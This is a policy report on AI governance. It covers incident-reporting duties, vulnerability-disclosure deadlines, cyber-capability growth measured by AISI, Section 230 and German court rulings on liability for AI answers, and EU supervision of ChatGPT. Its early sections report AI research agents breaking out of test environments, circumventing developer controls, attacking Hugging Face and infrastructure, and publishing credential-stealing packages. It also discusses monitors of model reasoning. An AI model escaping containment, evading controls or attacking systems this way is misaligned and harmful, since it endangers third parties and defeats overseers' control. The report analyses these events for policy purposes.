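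Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the Hugging Face attack. The institute argues that the incident fell under the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that a useful report would have to describe the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, the reporting duty might not have applied. Agents can do the same damage whether or not their model is on sale, so a model's market status is a poor basis for deciding what a regulator learns.

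OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare intrusion. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. It asks the Commission to clarify the definition and encourage reporting, perhaps by protecting companies from penalties for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do.

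California's law has a similar gap. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The institute recommends that developers report certain events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on both grounds. Anthropic's incidents would probably qualify only as cyberattacks, because Claude went through a connection that was already open. A duty to report such events is easier to follow than a duty to report harm, because a developer often cannot tell at first how much harm its agent has done.

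### Whether AI security needs its own discipline

The incidents have also revived the argument about whether AI needs its own concepts. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, say that long-established security practices could have prevented the breaches, and that companies discovered most of them late because they monitored their tests badly. The trade publication SC Media argues that AI needs a separate security discipline, because ordinary software follows fixed steps while an AI system works out its own way to a goal. Its best example is access control, where a key identifies the system requesting access but does not determine what an agent will do once inside.

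Anthropic's incidents mostly support McKinney and Python. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and watching the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The Hugging Face case partly supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws, but standard practice already assumes that any single barrier may fail and puts others behind it.

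SC Media is right that some useful measures have no close equivalent in older security work. OpenAI has software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company says the version in use by late August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for.

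Hugging Face and OpenAI both saw that something was wrong without having to understand the agents' reasoning, so SC Media goes too far when it says that existing monitoring tools cannot detect this kind of behaviour. Hugging Face caught the intrusion by looking for anomalies in its security records, though it used a language model to sort them. The alert that exposed the agents inside OpenAI on 19 July concerned unusual use of credentials, which security teams were watching for long before AI agents existed.

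Organisations that an agent might break into can therefore keep their existing incident response, provided someone reads the inbox promptly. Developers need to add checks on how their models reason and behave, but the staff who do this should not be in a separate department from security. OpenAI's early warning in May did not help in July partly because the people who had seen the agents' strange behaviour and those who handled the security incident had different information.

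## Setting deadlines when attacks and AI capabilities move fast

OpenAI had about six weeks between its first warning signs and the break-in at Hugging Face. Most rules for digital technology assume that people can use such intervals to write a patch, delete a post or pass a law. People who say that AI moves too fast for the rules may mean any of three things:

- Content spreads fast. A video can reach millions of people before a moderator sees it, which was the main worry about platforms.
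- Attacks happen fast. An intruder may exploit a flaw before its owner can close it.
- Capabilities improve fast. A law may describe models that are out of date when it takes effect.

Each needs a different remedy, and even a single speed can be hard to describe. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. This doesn't require AI, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Over the past year, the median time before victims noticed an intruder rose from 11 days to 14.

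### The deadlines now in use

The best-known deadline in cybersecurity comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its "90+30" policy gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and Project Zero then waited another 30 before publishing the details. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allowed only seven days for a fix if attackers were already using the flaw. Willis (2025) explains that the policy aimed to make vendors write thorough patches faster and to get more users to install them. The other deadlines in the table come from legislation. Legislators seldom explain their numbers, so the last column is partly interpretation.

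| Source of the deadline | Time allowed | What it was fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure custom | 90 days from the report to the vendor | Engineers' time to write a patch while the flaw stays secret |
| Disclosure custom, flaw under attack | 7 days | Users' need for protection once secrecy has failed |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 for a fuller notice, after the maker learns that attackers are using a flaw | Authorities' need to warn others |
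| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach | A company's time to establish the basic facts |
| EU regulation on terrorist content | 1 hour after an official removal order | The speed at which posts spread |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images | The spread of images, with time to check the request |
| EU AI Act | About 40 months from proposal to entry into force | Negotiations between EU institutions |

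Takedown deadlines are based on the assumption that deleting a post prevents most of the remaining harm. They still work for a harmful AI-generated image, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of a problem, which can be long after the problem began. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest agent intrusions. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that reports under the Cyber Resilience Act will increasingly describe attacks that are already over. The 24-hour rule is worth keeping because such reports can still help the next victim, but it does not make anyone look for intrusions sooner.

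The 90-day custom had a reasonable basis. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported within the deadline. Keeping flaws secret during that time also seemed fairly safe. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, about 1.4% would be rediscovered within 90 days.

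### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Security companies publish figures for "time to exploit" that differ too much to be measuring the same thing. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports a fall from 745 days to 44. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before a patch was available. *Certifying Ghosts* uses data in which the median for 2025 is zero days from disclosure.

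Lbath and colleagues found almost no change from 2022 to 2026 in the time between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. They counted only flaws listed within 90 days, and the median was between two and five days in every year. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of their CVE record, with no trend.

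Part of the disagreement comes from using means in one case and medians in the other. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean time from patch to exploitation is −7 days, but the median is 5 days. A few flaws that attackers had secretly used for months may make the mean negative, and a shorter deadline after discovery would not have helped the victims of those attacks.

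The dates are also often missing or unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found disclosure dates for 98% but patch dates for only 15.7%. For 2,401 of them, the earliest exploitation date was the day someone added the vulnerability to a catalogue, which may be years after the first attack. In an early version of their data, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code. After excluding batches and pairs of dates they could not put in order, they found 59 vulnerabilities whose first recorded patch came a median of 7.6 days after the first recorded exploitation.

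In these records, attackers use many flaws within days of publication and some before it, but this was already true before AI could find flaws in real software. Google's average had fallen to five days by 2023. Lbath and colleagues report that public attack code did not appear sooner in 2026 than in earlier years.

### How long a fix takes to reach users

A vendor first has to write the patch. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only 28 fixes. The yearly medians stay just below the limit, so some vendors may be working to the deadline and could go faster. Google's Chrome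 browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026, compared with 50 days in 2020 to 2023.

Users then have to install the patch, and they are fixing fewer flaws and taking longer to do it. CyberScoop reports Verizon's finding that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the government catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that his company, Qualys, contributed more than a billion patching records to this research. Qualys sells security software, so it benefits from concern about slow patching, but the number of records makes the result hard to dismiss. Part of the explanation, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, is that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than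 the year before.

Some users also have to wait after a component's maker has finished a fix, because the companies that build products from the component have not yet passed it on. Willis calls this the "upstream patch gap". AI services have many layers of such companies, so a deadline for the component's maker may do little for an AI company's customers.

### Whether AI speeds up defenders too

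AI seems to have made finding flaws much faster. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's records named an AI system as the finder, but most records named no tool, so the real share is probably higher.

The best evidence that defenders benefit comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a few large American companies early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies without access. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

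That fall does not show that the model prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number, the share halves. Still, the extra disclosures created a real danger of more attacks, but the attacks did not increase. Anthropic also chose the companies, which are among the richest software makers in the world.

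Smaller maintainers, by contrast, had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported to them directly by November 2026, or 5%. Vendors had fixed 82 of 87 flaws reported by Big Sleep, a Google programme that sends fewer, selected reports. Lbath and colleagues caution that such programmes' reports also differ in age and severity, so how they are sent may not explain the whole gap. CIS says that backlogs forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests that AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to a fix, for example by drafting patches and tests.

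AI also makes secrecy less reliable. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour. Another researcher had agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but others found and published the same class of flaw within hours. These are individual cases, but they cast doubt on the old assumption that the person who finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.

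### How much capabilities could grow during a delay

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI also measured how quickly models improve at cyberattacks. It assigned each test task a length, the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

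In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's tests of software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. If the doubling continued at a steady rate, the growth during a delay would be:

growth factor = 2^(delay in months ÷ doubling time in months)

| Delay | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 |
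| 90 days | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 6 | 3 |
| 3 years | 200 | 23 |

The last column uses AISI's estimate from November 2025. Three months of further work changed the three-year factor from 23 to about 200, which is one reason not to treat either number as a forecast.

The tests also cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. A 200-fold increase from 16 minutes would reach about 53 hours, but the longest task takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and both it and GPT-5.5 did much better than expected from the trend. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

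The harm a model causes depends on who can use it, how well the targets defend themselves, and whether attackers lacked skill in the first place, so a model that can handle tasks six times as long does not cause six times as much harm. Harm could also rise suddenly if a small improvement let a model complete a whole attack without help.

The calculation is still useful for comparing delays. Capabilities change fairly little during a 90-day disclosure period, so the case for shortening that period depends mainly on the speed of attacks and the chance of rediscovery. A law that takes three years is more likely to describe outdated models, even if capabilities change at the slower rate.

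### Shorter deadlines or rules triggered by capability

Two leading groups that find security flaws have chosen shorter disclosure deadlines. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* says Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027.

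Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Project Zero uses one limit for all its reports because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. But severity does affect how much harm an attack does, and a maintainer with 50 reports has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic's two limits give some guidance on that decision.

With a short deadline, a flaw may be published before anyone has fixed it. Even the Chrome team's recent median time to fix a flaw is longer than 30 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, vendors warned that they might have to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more severe ones, and that some vendors might stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins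 expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Anthropic has already given maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had passed its existing limit.

Operators of power and water systems are less able to update software quickly. *SoK*, a survey of critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), points out that these systems run continuously and leave little time for testing changes. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, which is a sensible exception.

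The other remedy is a rule that takes effect when tests show that a model has reached a set level of capability. Legislators would choose the duties in advance, such as stronger security or limits on access, so the duties could come into force without another three years of negotiation. AI companies already set similar thresholds for cyber capabilities in their own policies, although Lbath and colleagues note that the companies mostly do the testing themselves.

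Such a rule can fail if the test stops working. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without that limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. A result can also go out of date without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator would need the power to replace a test and to retest updated models.

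The trigger may also come too late to contain a capability. In Anthropic's comparison, the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was released four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Restricting the first model to cross a threshold may therefore give defenders only a few extra months.

Shorter deadlines suit disclosing flaws, because the vendor knows what to fix. Capability triggers are better for duties on developers that would otherwise wait for a new law. Anthropic's public record of its reports should provide an early check on the 30-day limit. If many serious flaws are still unfixed when the limit expires in 2027, and attackers then exploit them, the limit is too short for maintainers.

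## Deciding who is liable for what a model produces

A takedown deadline gives a service time to delete content that someone else posted. If the service's own AI model generated the content, a court must first decide whether the service is an intermediary, which carries or hosts what others say, or is responsible for the content as its own.

The law protects intermediaries because someone else made the content and the host cannot check all of it. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court decision, recounts how Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this reasoning to search engines in 2018. A search engine usually has no relationship with the people who write the pages it finds, so it cannot easily investigate their claims. A duty to check every page in advance would threaten search engines, and people could hardly use the internet without them. A search engine therefore has to act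 only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The victim can still sue whoever wrote the page.

### The American and European tests

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Such a provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a service can lose its protection for content it only helped create or develop. According to the appeals court opinion in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (FindLaw), Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law. It would therefore not help a company accused of training a model on pirated books.

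The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for content a user asked it to store only if the host does not know the content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. Section 230 has no such condition, so an American service that ignores a complaint about a user's libel generally keeps its protection.

Suppose a web page falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning its guests. One AI model quotes the page. Another mixes up two restaurants and writes an accusation that does not appear on any web page. A third, which a stranger uploaded to a repository, produces the same accusation on the computer of someone who downloaded the model.

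| Activity | Who made the content | Section 230 | EU hosting exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model quotes a web page exactly | The page's author | Probably applies | Uncertain, but German courts protect search engines similarly |
| A model writes new text | The company running the model, at least in part | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| A repository hosts a model that someone else made | The person who uploaded it | Probably applies | Applies until the repository knows of something illegal and fails to act |

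The quotation is the closest to an ordinary search result. The EU exemption fits it awkwardly, because the restaurant's accuser never asked the AI company to store the page. A quotation can also become a new accusation if the model attaches it to the wrong person.

The company that runs the second model can argue that the model's text derives from the writing by other people that it was trained on. According to a Mondaq article on product liability, this argument is difficult to sustain when the output reproduces no particular source. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has not relied on it consistently. In *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, Marcus quotes a May 2023 Senate hearing where a senator reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Altman replied that companies bear much of the responsibility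 but users do too. He has a point about users, since someone who asks a model to invent a libel and then publishes it has helped create it. But Section 230 allows for several creators, so the user's responsibility would not remove the company's.

The repository stores and distributes a file for the person who uploaded it, much as a video site does. It wrote neither the accusation nor the model. According to the FindLaw opinion, Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would require a service to monitor other people's content. A duty to test every uploaded model for defamatory answers would require such monitoring, so Section 230 would bar the claim. This conclusion rests on the wording of the law, not on a ruling about a repository. It would be weaker if the repository also ran the model on its own servers and sold the answers, because the repository would then supply text as well as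 a file.

### Bouck v. Meta

American courts have begun to distinguish between writing content and distributing it. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* describes two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Both involved schemes to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks and then sell at a profit.

In Bouck v. Meta, investors alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's message and generates more text and images to promote it. On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' ideas, but considered that wording "still the creation of Meta".

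On the same day, he dismissed a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The judge considered those algorithms neutral tools because the scammers alone had chosen what the advertisements said.

Other American courts have set different limits on Section 230. A second Mondaq article, on Section 230 and generative AI, contrasts two rulings from 2024. One held that X could use AI to moderate posts without losing its protection. In the other, Anderson v. TikTok, a federal appeals court decided that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's personalised recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child, although a user had made the video. If other courts follow Anderson, even a model that only selects and quotes might lose its protection.

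Bouck is limited as a precedent. The judge had to assume at that stage that the investors' allegations were true, so nobody established which words Meta's tool had written. In June, he dismissed the case on other grounds. The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped create false statements. But a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities, and this argument brought their case under that statute.

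### German rulings on Google's AI answers

A court in Munich has given the fullest judgment on the question so far. The case concerned an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a publishing house's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also connected two publishing companies with unrelated firms accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

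The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

On 28 May, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sorts the reasoning into three parts:

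- The overview presented the results in its own words and with its own structure, including advice on what customers should do.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of its sources, which the court considered the most important point.
- If Google were not responsible, the victims might have no one to sue, because the authors of the linked pages had never made the claims.

The judges also rejected the practical argument for protecting search engines. Google cannot investigate every website, but it can compare its own overview with the source pages. Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the overview was understandable on its own, and that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it.

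Google announced an appeal but then settled, so no higher court reviewed the judgment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. On 24 September, a court in Aachen adopted the judgment's reasoning in a case about a doctor who had left his post as head of a hospital department. People who searched for the reason he left found AI answers describing a serious criminal allegation and court proceedings. The proceedings were real but involved another man. The court ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer without hearing from the company first, and Google can still challenge the order.

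On 1 June, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google merely provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. But this was a trade mark case, so the court had to decide whether Google had used the brands in its own advertising. The Berlin answers also summarised other websites accurately, while the Munich and Aachen answers made connections that appeared in no source. A court could therefore agree with all three outcomes.

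The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favors the Berlin approach. It points out that search engines have always used software to select and arrange information, so presenting a summary in ordinary sentences does not automatically make the operator its author. It also warns that making Google responsible for every answer could lead to overly strict moderation. These are good arguments about accurate summaries, but they leave open who should be liable for a claim that appears in no source.

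A Hamburg court had suggested a compromise on 29 September 2025, in a case about invented customer complaints. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court attributed the AI overview directly to Google but did not hold it liable for every technical error. Google had to act once the affected company showed that the statement was false. The Munich court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint. In Hamburg, Munich and Aachen, the victim had complained before going to court and Google had not resolved the matter. None of these rulings therefore shows that a German company would be liable for a false answer it had never heard about.

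### A defence to liability, not immunity from suit

Lawyers often call Section 230 an "immunity", and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide what kind of immunity it is. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of encouraging addictive behaviour in young people and failing to protect them from harmful content. A trial court had let some of the claims proceed, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately.

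On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. Immunity from suit is a right to avoid trial, which a party would lose if it had to wait until the end of the case to appeal. A party with only a defence to liability can still win at trial or on appeal afterwards. The judges reasoned that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to create immunity from suit. Meta relied on the statute's phrase "No cause of action may be brought", but the judges read it as part of a rule that Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

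EFF objects that the judges ignored a 2008 decision in which a larger panel of the same court said that Section 230 must protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles". This is a serious concern for a small host that cannot afford a trial. However, a trial judge can still dismiss a case early, as happened in Suddeth. The ruling's main effect is that a company whose defence fails at that stage can usually appeal only when the case ends, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims against Meta. A model repository in the western United States could have a sound defence and still pay for a long case before an appeals court agreed.

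### Suing over the product

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works rather than what its users posted. Product liability makes manufacturers and distributors responsible for injuries that a defective product causes. The defect may be a flawed design or a missing warning. Strict liability does not require the plaintiff to prove that the company was careless, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury.

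In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for her poor mental health, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports. The companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside, but the judge refused on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff whatever content she saw. The judge had repeatedly told the jury not to blame the companies for activities that Section 230 protects. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that in April the highest court in Massachusetts also allowed a case about Instagram's design to go ahead.

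The Mondaq article on product liability predicts that people who sue AI companies will use the same approach. They may argue that a company knew its chatbot could make users emotionally dependent on it or reinforce their delusions, but failed to warn them or intervene. Florida has already sued OpenAI and Altman on theories of defective design and failure to warn.

The California verdict only partly helps these plaintiffs. Meta could argue that the harm came from other people's videos, which an AI company can hardly say about its own model's answers. But the jury could consider Instagram's features separately from the posts, while a chatbot's main feature is the text it writes. A complaint that a chatbot encouraged a delusion is about both design and content. A claim that the company did not check users' ages, or gave no warning about long conversations, is easier to separate from what the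 chatbot wrote. The verdict is also only a trial result, and Meta expects an appeals court to overturn it.

### The free-speech objection

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that the ideas in a model's answers are not products. Its main example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988, two people ate wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to believe were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, holding that a book's paper and binding may be a product but its ideas are not. The judges feared that liability would discourage people from writing about anything that might lead to injury, such as cutting trees or keeping bees. Other courts have used similar reasoning to reject claims that blamed a suicide on Dungeons & Dragons and the Columbine school shooting on video games.

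FIRE thinks the danger is greater for AI, where one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against developers. An AI developer cannot review every possible answer the way a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it. The developer might therefore stop its model from discussing medicine, chemicals or home repairs at all, and users would lose much useful advice.

One reply is that a model predicts likely words without meaning anything by them, so its output may not count as speech under the US Constitution's First Amendment. American courts have not settled this. The Munich court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight partly because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's conviction. This reply is incomplete because readers can benefit from true information whatever its source, and they would be the ones to lose it.

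A better reply is that protecting a chatbot's developer may leave the victim with nobody to sue. The mushroom book's publisher had printed someone else's work, so the injured readers could at least try to sue the author, but a chatbot's answer has no other author. The Winter judges were worried about authors too, so this argument does not defeat the objection. But it shows that the case for protecting a publisher does not automatically apply to a company whose model writes the text.

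Strict liability for every false sentence would cause much of what FIRE fears. Under a negligence rule, developers would be liable for fewer honest mistakes, since a court would ask what the developer knew and could reasonably have done. FIRE also objects to negligence claims over a model's answers, but it accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently when the same system acts as a companion or carries out tasks. Its argument is therefore weakest against claims about features such as those in the social media cases.

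### Notice and takedown without a post to delete

Under notice and takedown, a person reports an item and the host deletes it if it judges the item illegal. This works for a post, which has an address and stays the same until somebody changes it, but a model's answer has neither property. The Berlin court noted that Google's AI writes each answer anew, so nobody can be sure of getting the same one twice. A person who complains should therefore keep a copy. In Munich, the publishers relied on emails with the overviews attached and a printout of the search results.

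A developer cannot delete one sentence from a model's weights, but it can retrain the model or filter its output. Retraining is as imprecise here as it is for prompt injection. If the answer depends on web pages, the developer can also change which pages the model receives, or check the answer against them before showing it. Blocking every answer that mentions a person's name is more reliable, but would also block answers about other people with that name.

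These measures are all less final than deleting a post. Google told the Munich court that a revision of its system had removed the disputed texts, and later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still found a risk that the claims would return. If a correction reduced a false claim from every answer to one in 1,000, and 50,000 people a year asked about the victim, about 50 people a year would still read the claim.

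After a complaint, the developer should therefore have a duty to stop the model from repeating the claim in any wording. An inspector could test this by asking the model the same question in hundreds of ways, including follow-up questions like those that produced the Aachen answers. A court would have to decide how rare repetitions must be for the developer to have met this duty.

The complaint is still useful because it establishes when the company knew about the problem. In Bouck, Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen the warning signs. The judge called this argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. A specific complaint makes that question less important, even if the company uses software to read complaints.

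A repository can follow the older procedure more closely, because an uploaded model has an address and the repository can delete the file. Deciding whether to delete a model is harder than deciding whether to delete a post, because nobody can see an illegal sentence by looking at the weights. The repository would have to rely on the uploader's description, the complainant's evidence or its own tests. Deletion also stops lawful downloads and does not remove copies that people already have. Unlike the remaining copies of a pirated film, those copies can produce new material that nobody has yet reported. Victims would have to pursue whoever generated or published it, if they can identify that person.

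## Choosing which AI services and cloud providers to supervise

Liability rules apply after somebody has been harmed, but supervision starts earlier, when a regulator picks companies and requires them to look for and reduce dangers. Regulators can't watch every website, so under platform law, services are usually chosen by their number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

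A threshold based on user numbers assumes that harm grows with the audience. This is reasonable for a social network, where a false rumour about an election matters more if millions of voters see it. An AI model can also affect millions of people through ordinary conversations, but it can do serious damage with only one user, or with none outside the company that built it.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

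On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI assistant in that category. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains the decision in only two sentences. It says ChatGPT can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission also designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms that day, because they let users spread content to the public.

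The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT gained this ability when OpenAI connected it to the web. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). Two similar models can therefore fall into different categories under the Act because they are built into different products.

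ChatGPT easily passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for its search function, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but far fewer than Google Search (364 million). The companies supply these figures themselves, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the companies' counting methods. The method matters most for services near the threshold, such as Roblox, which declared 46.6 million. A service that falls below the threshold can lose its designation, as one did in May 2025.

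The user count also rose much faster than the Commission acted. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports 11.2 million users in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. OpenAI reported 120 million by October 2025, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The designation came ten months after the October 2025 figure, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT will have been far above the threshold for at least 14 months before the additional duties apply.

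OpenAI must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. The Commission lists these risks as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also undergo independent annual audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements it shows. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

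Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how the organisation AlgorithmWatch has used the data rules to investigate whether a similar product, Google's AI Overviews, harms media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to request comparable data about how ChatGPT chooses its sources.

### Whether ordinary chat is covered

The 159.1 million figure counts only people who used ChatGPT to search. Many conversations involve no web search, because the model can answer from its weights alone when someone asks for help with a letter or talks for hours about a divorce. Some of the harm to mental well-being that the Act covers is likely to arise in these conversations.

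In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) concludes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open. Article 34 of the Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think chat could qualify as one. In its announcement, the Commission claims the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable, but does not say whether chat is one.

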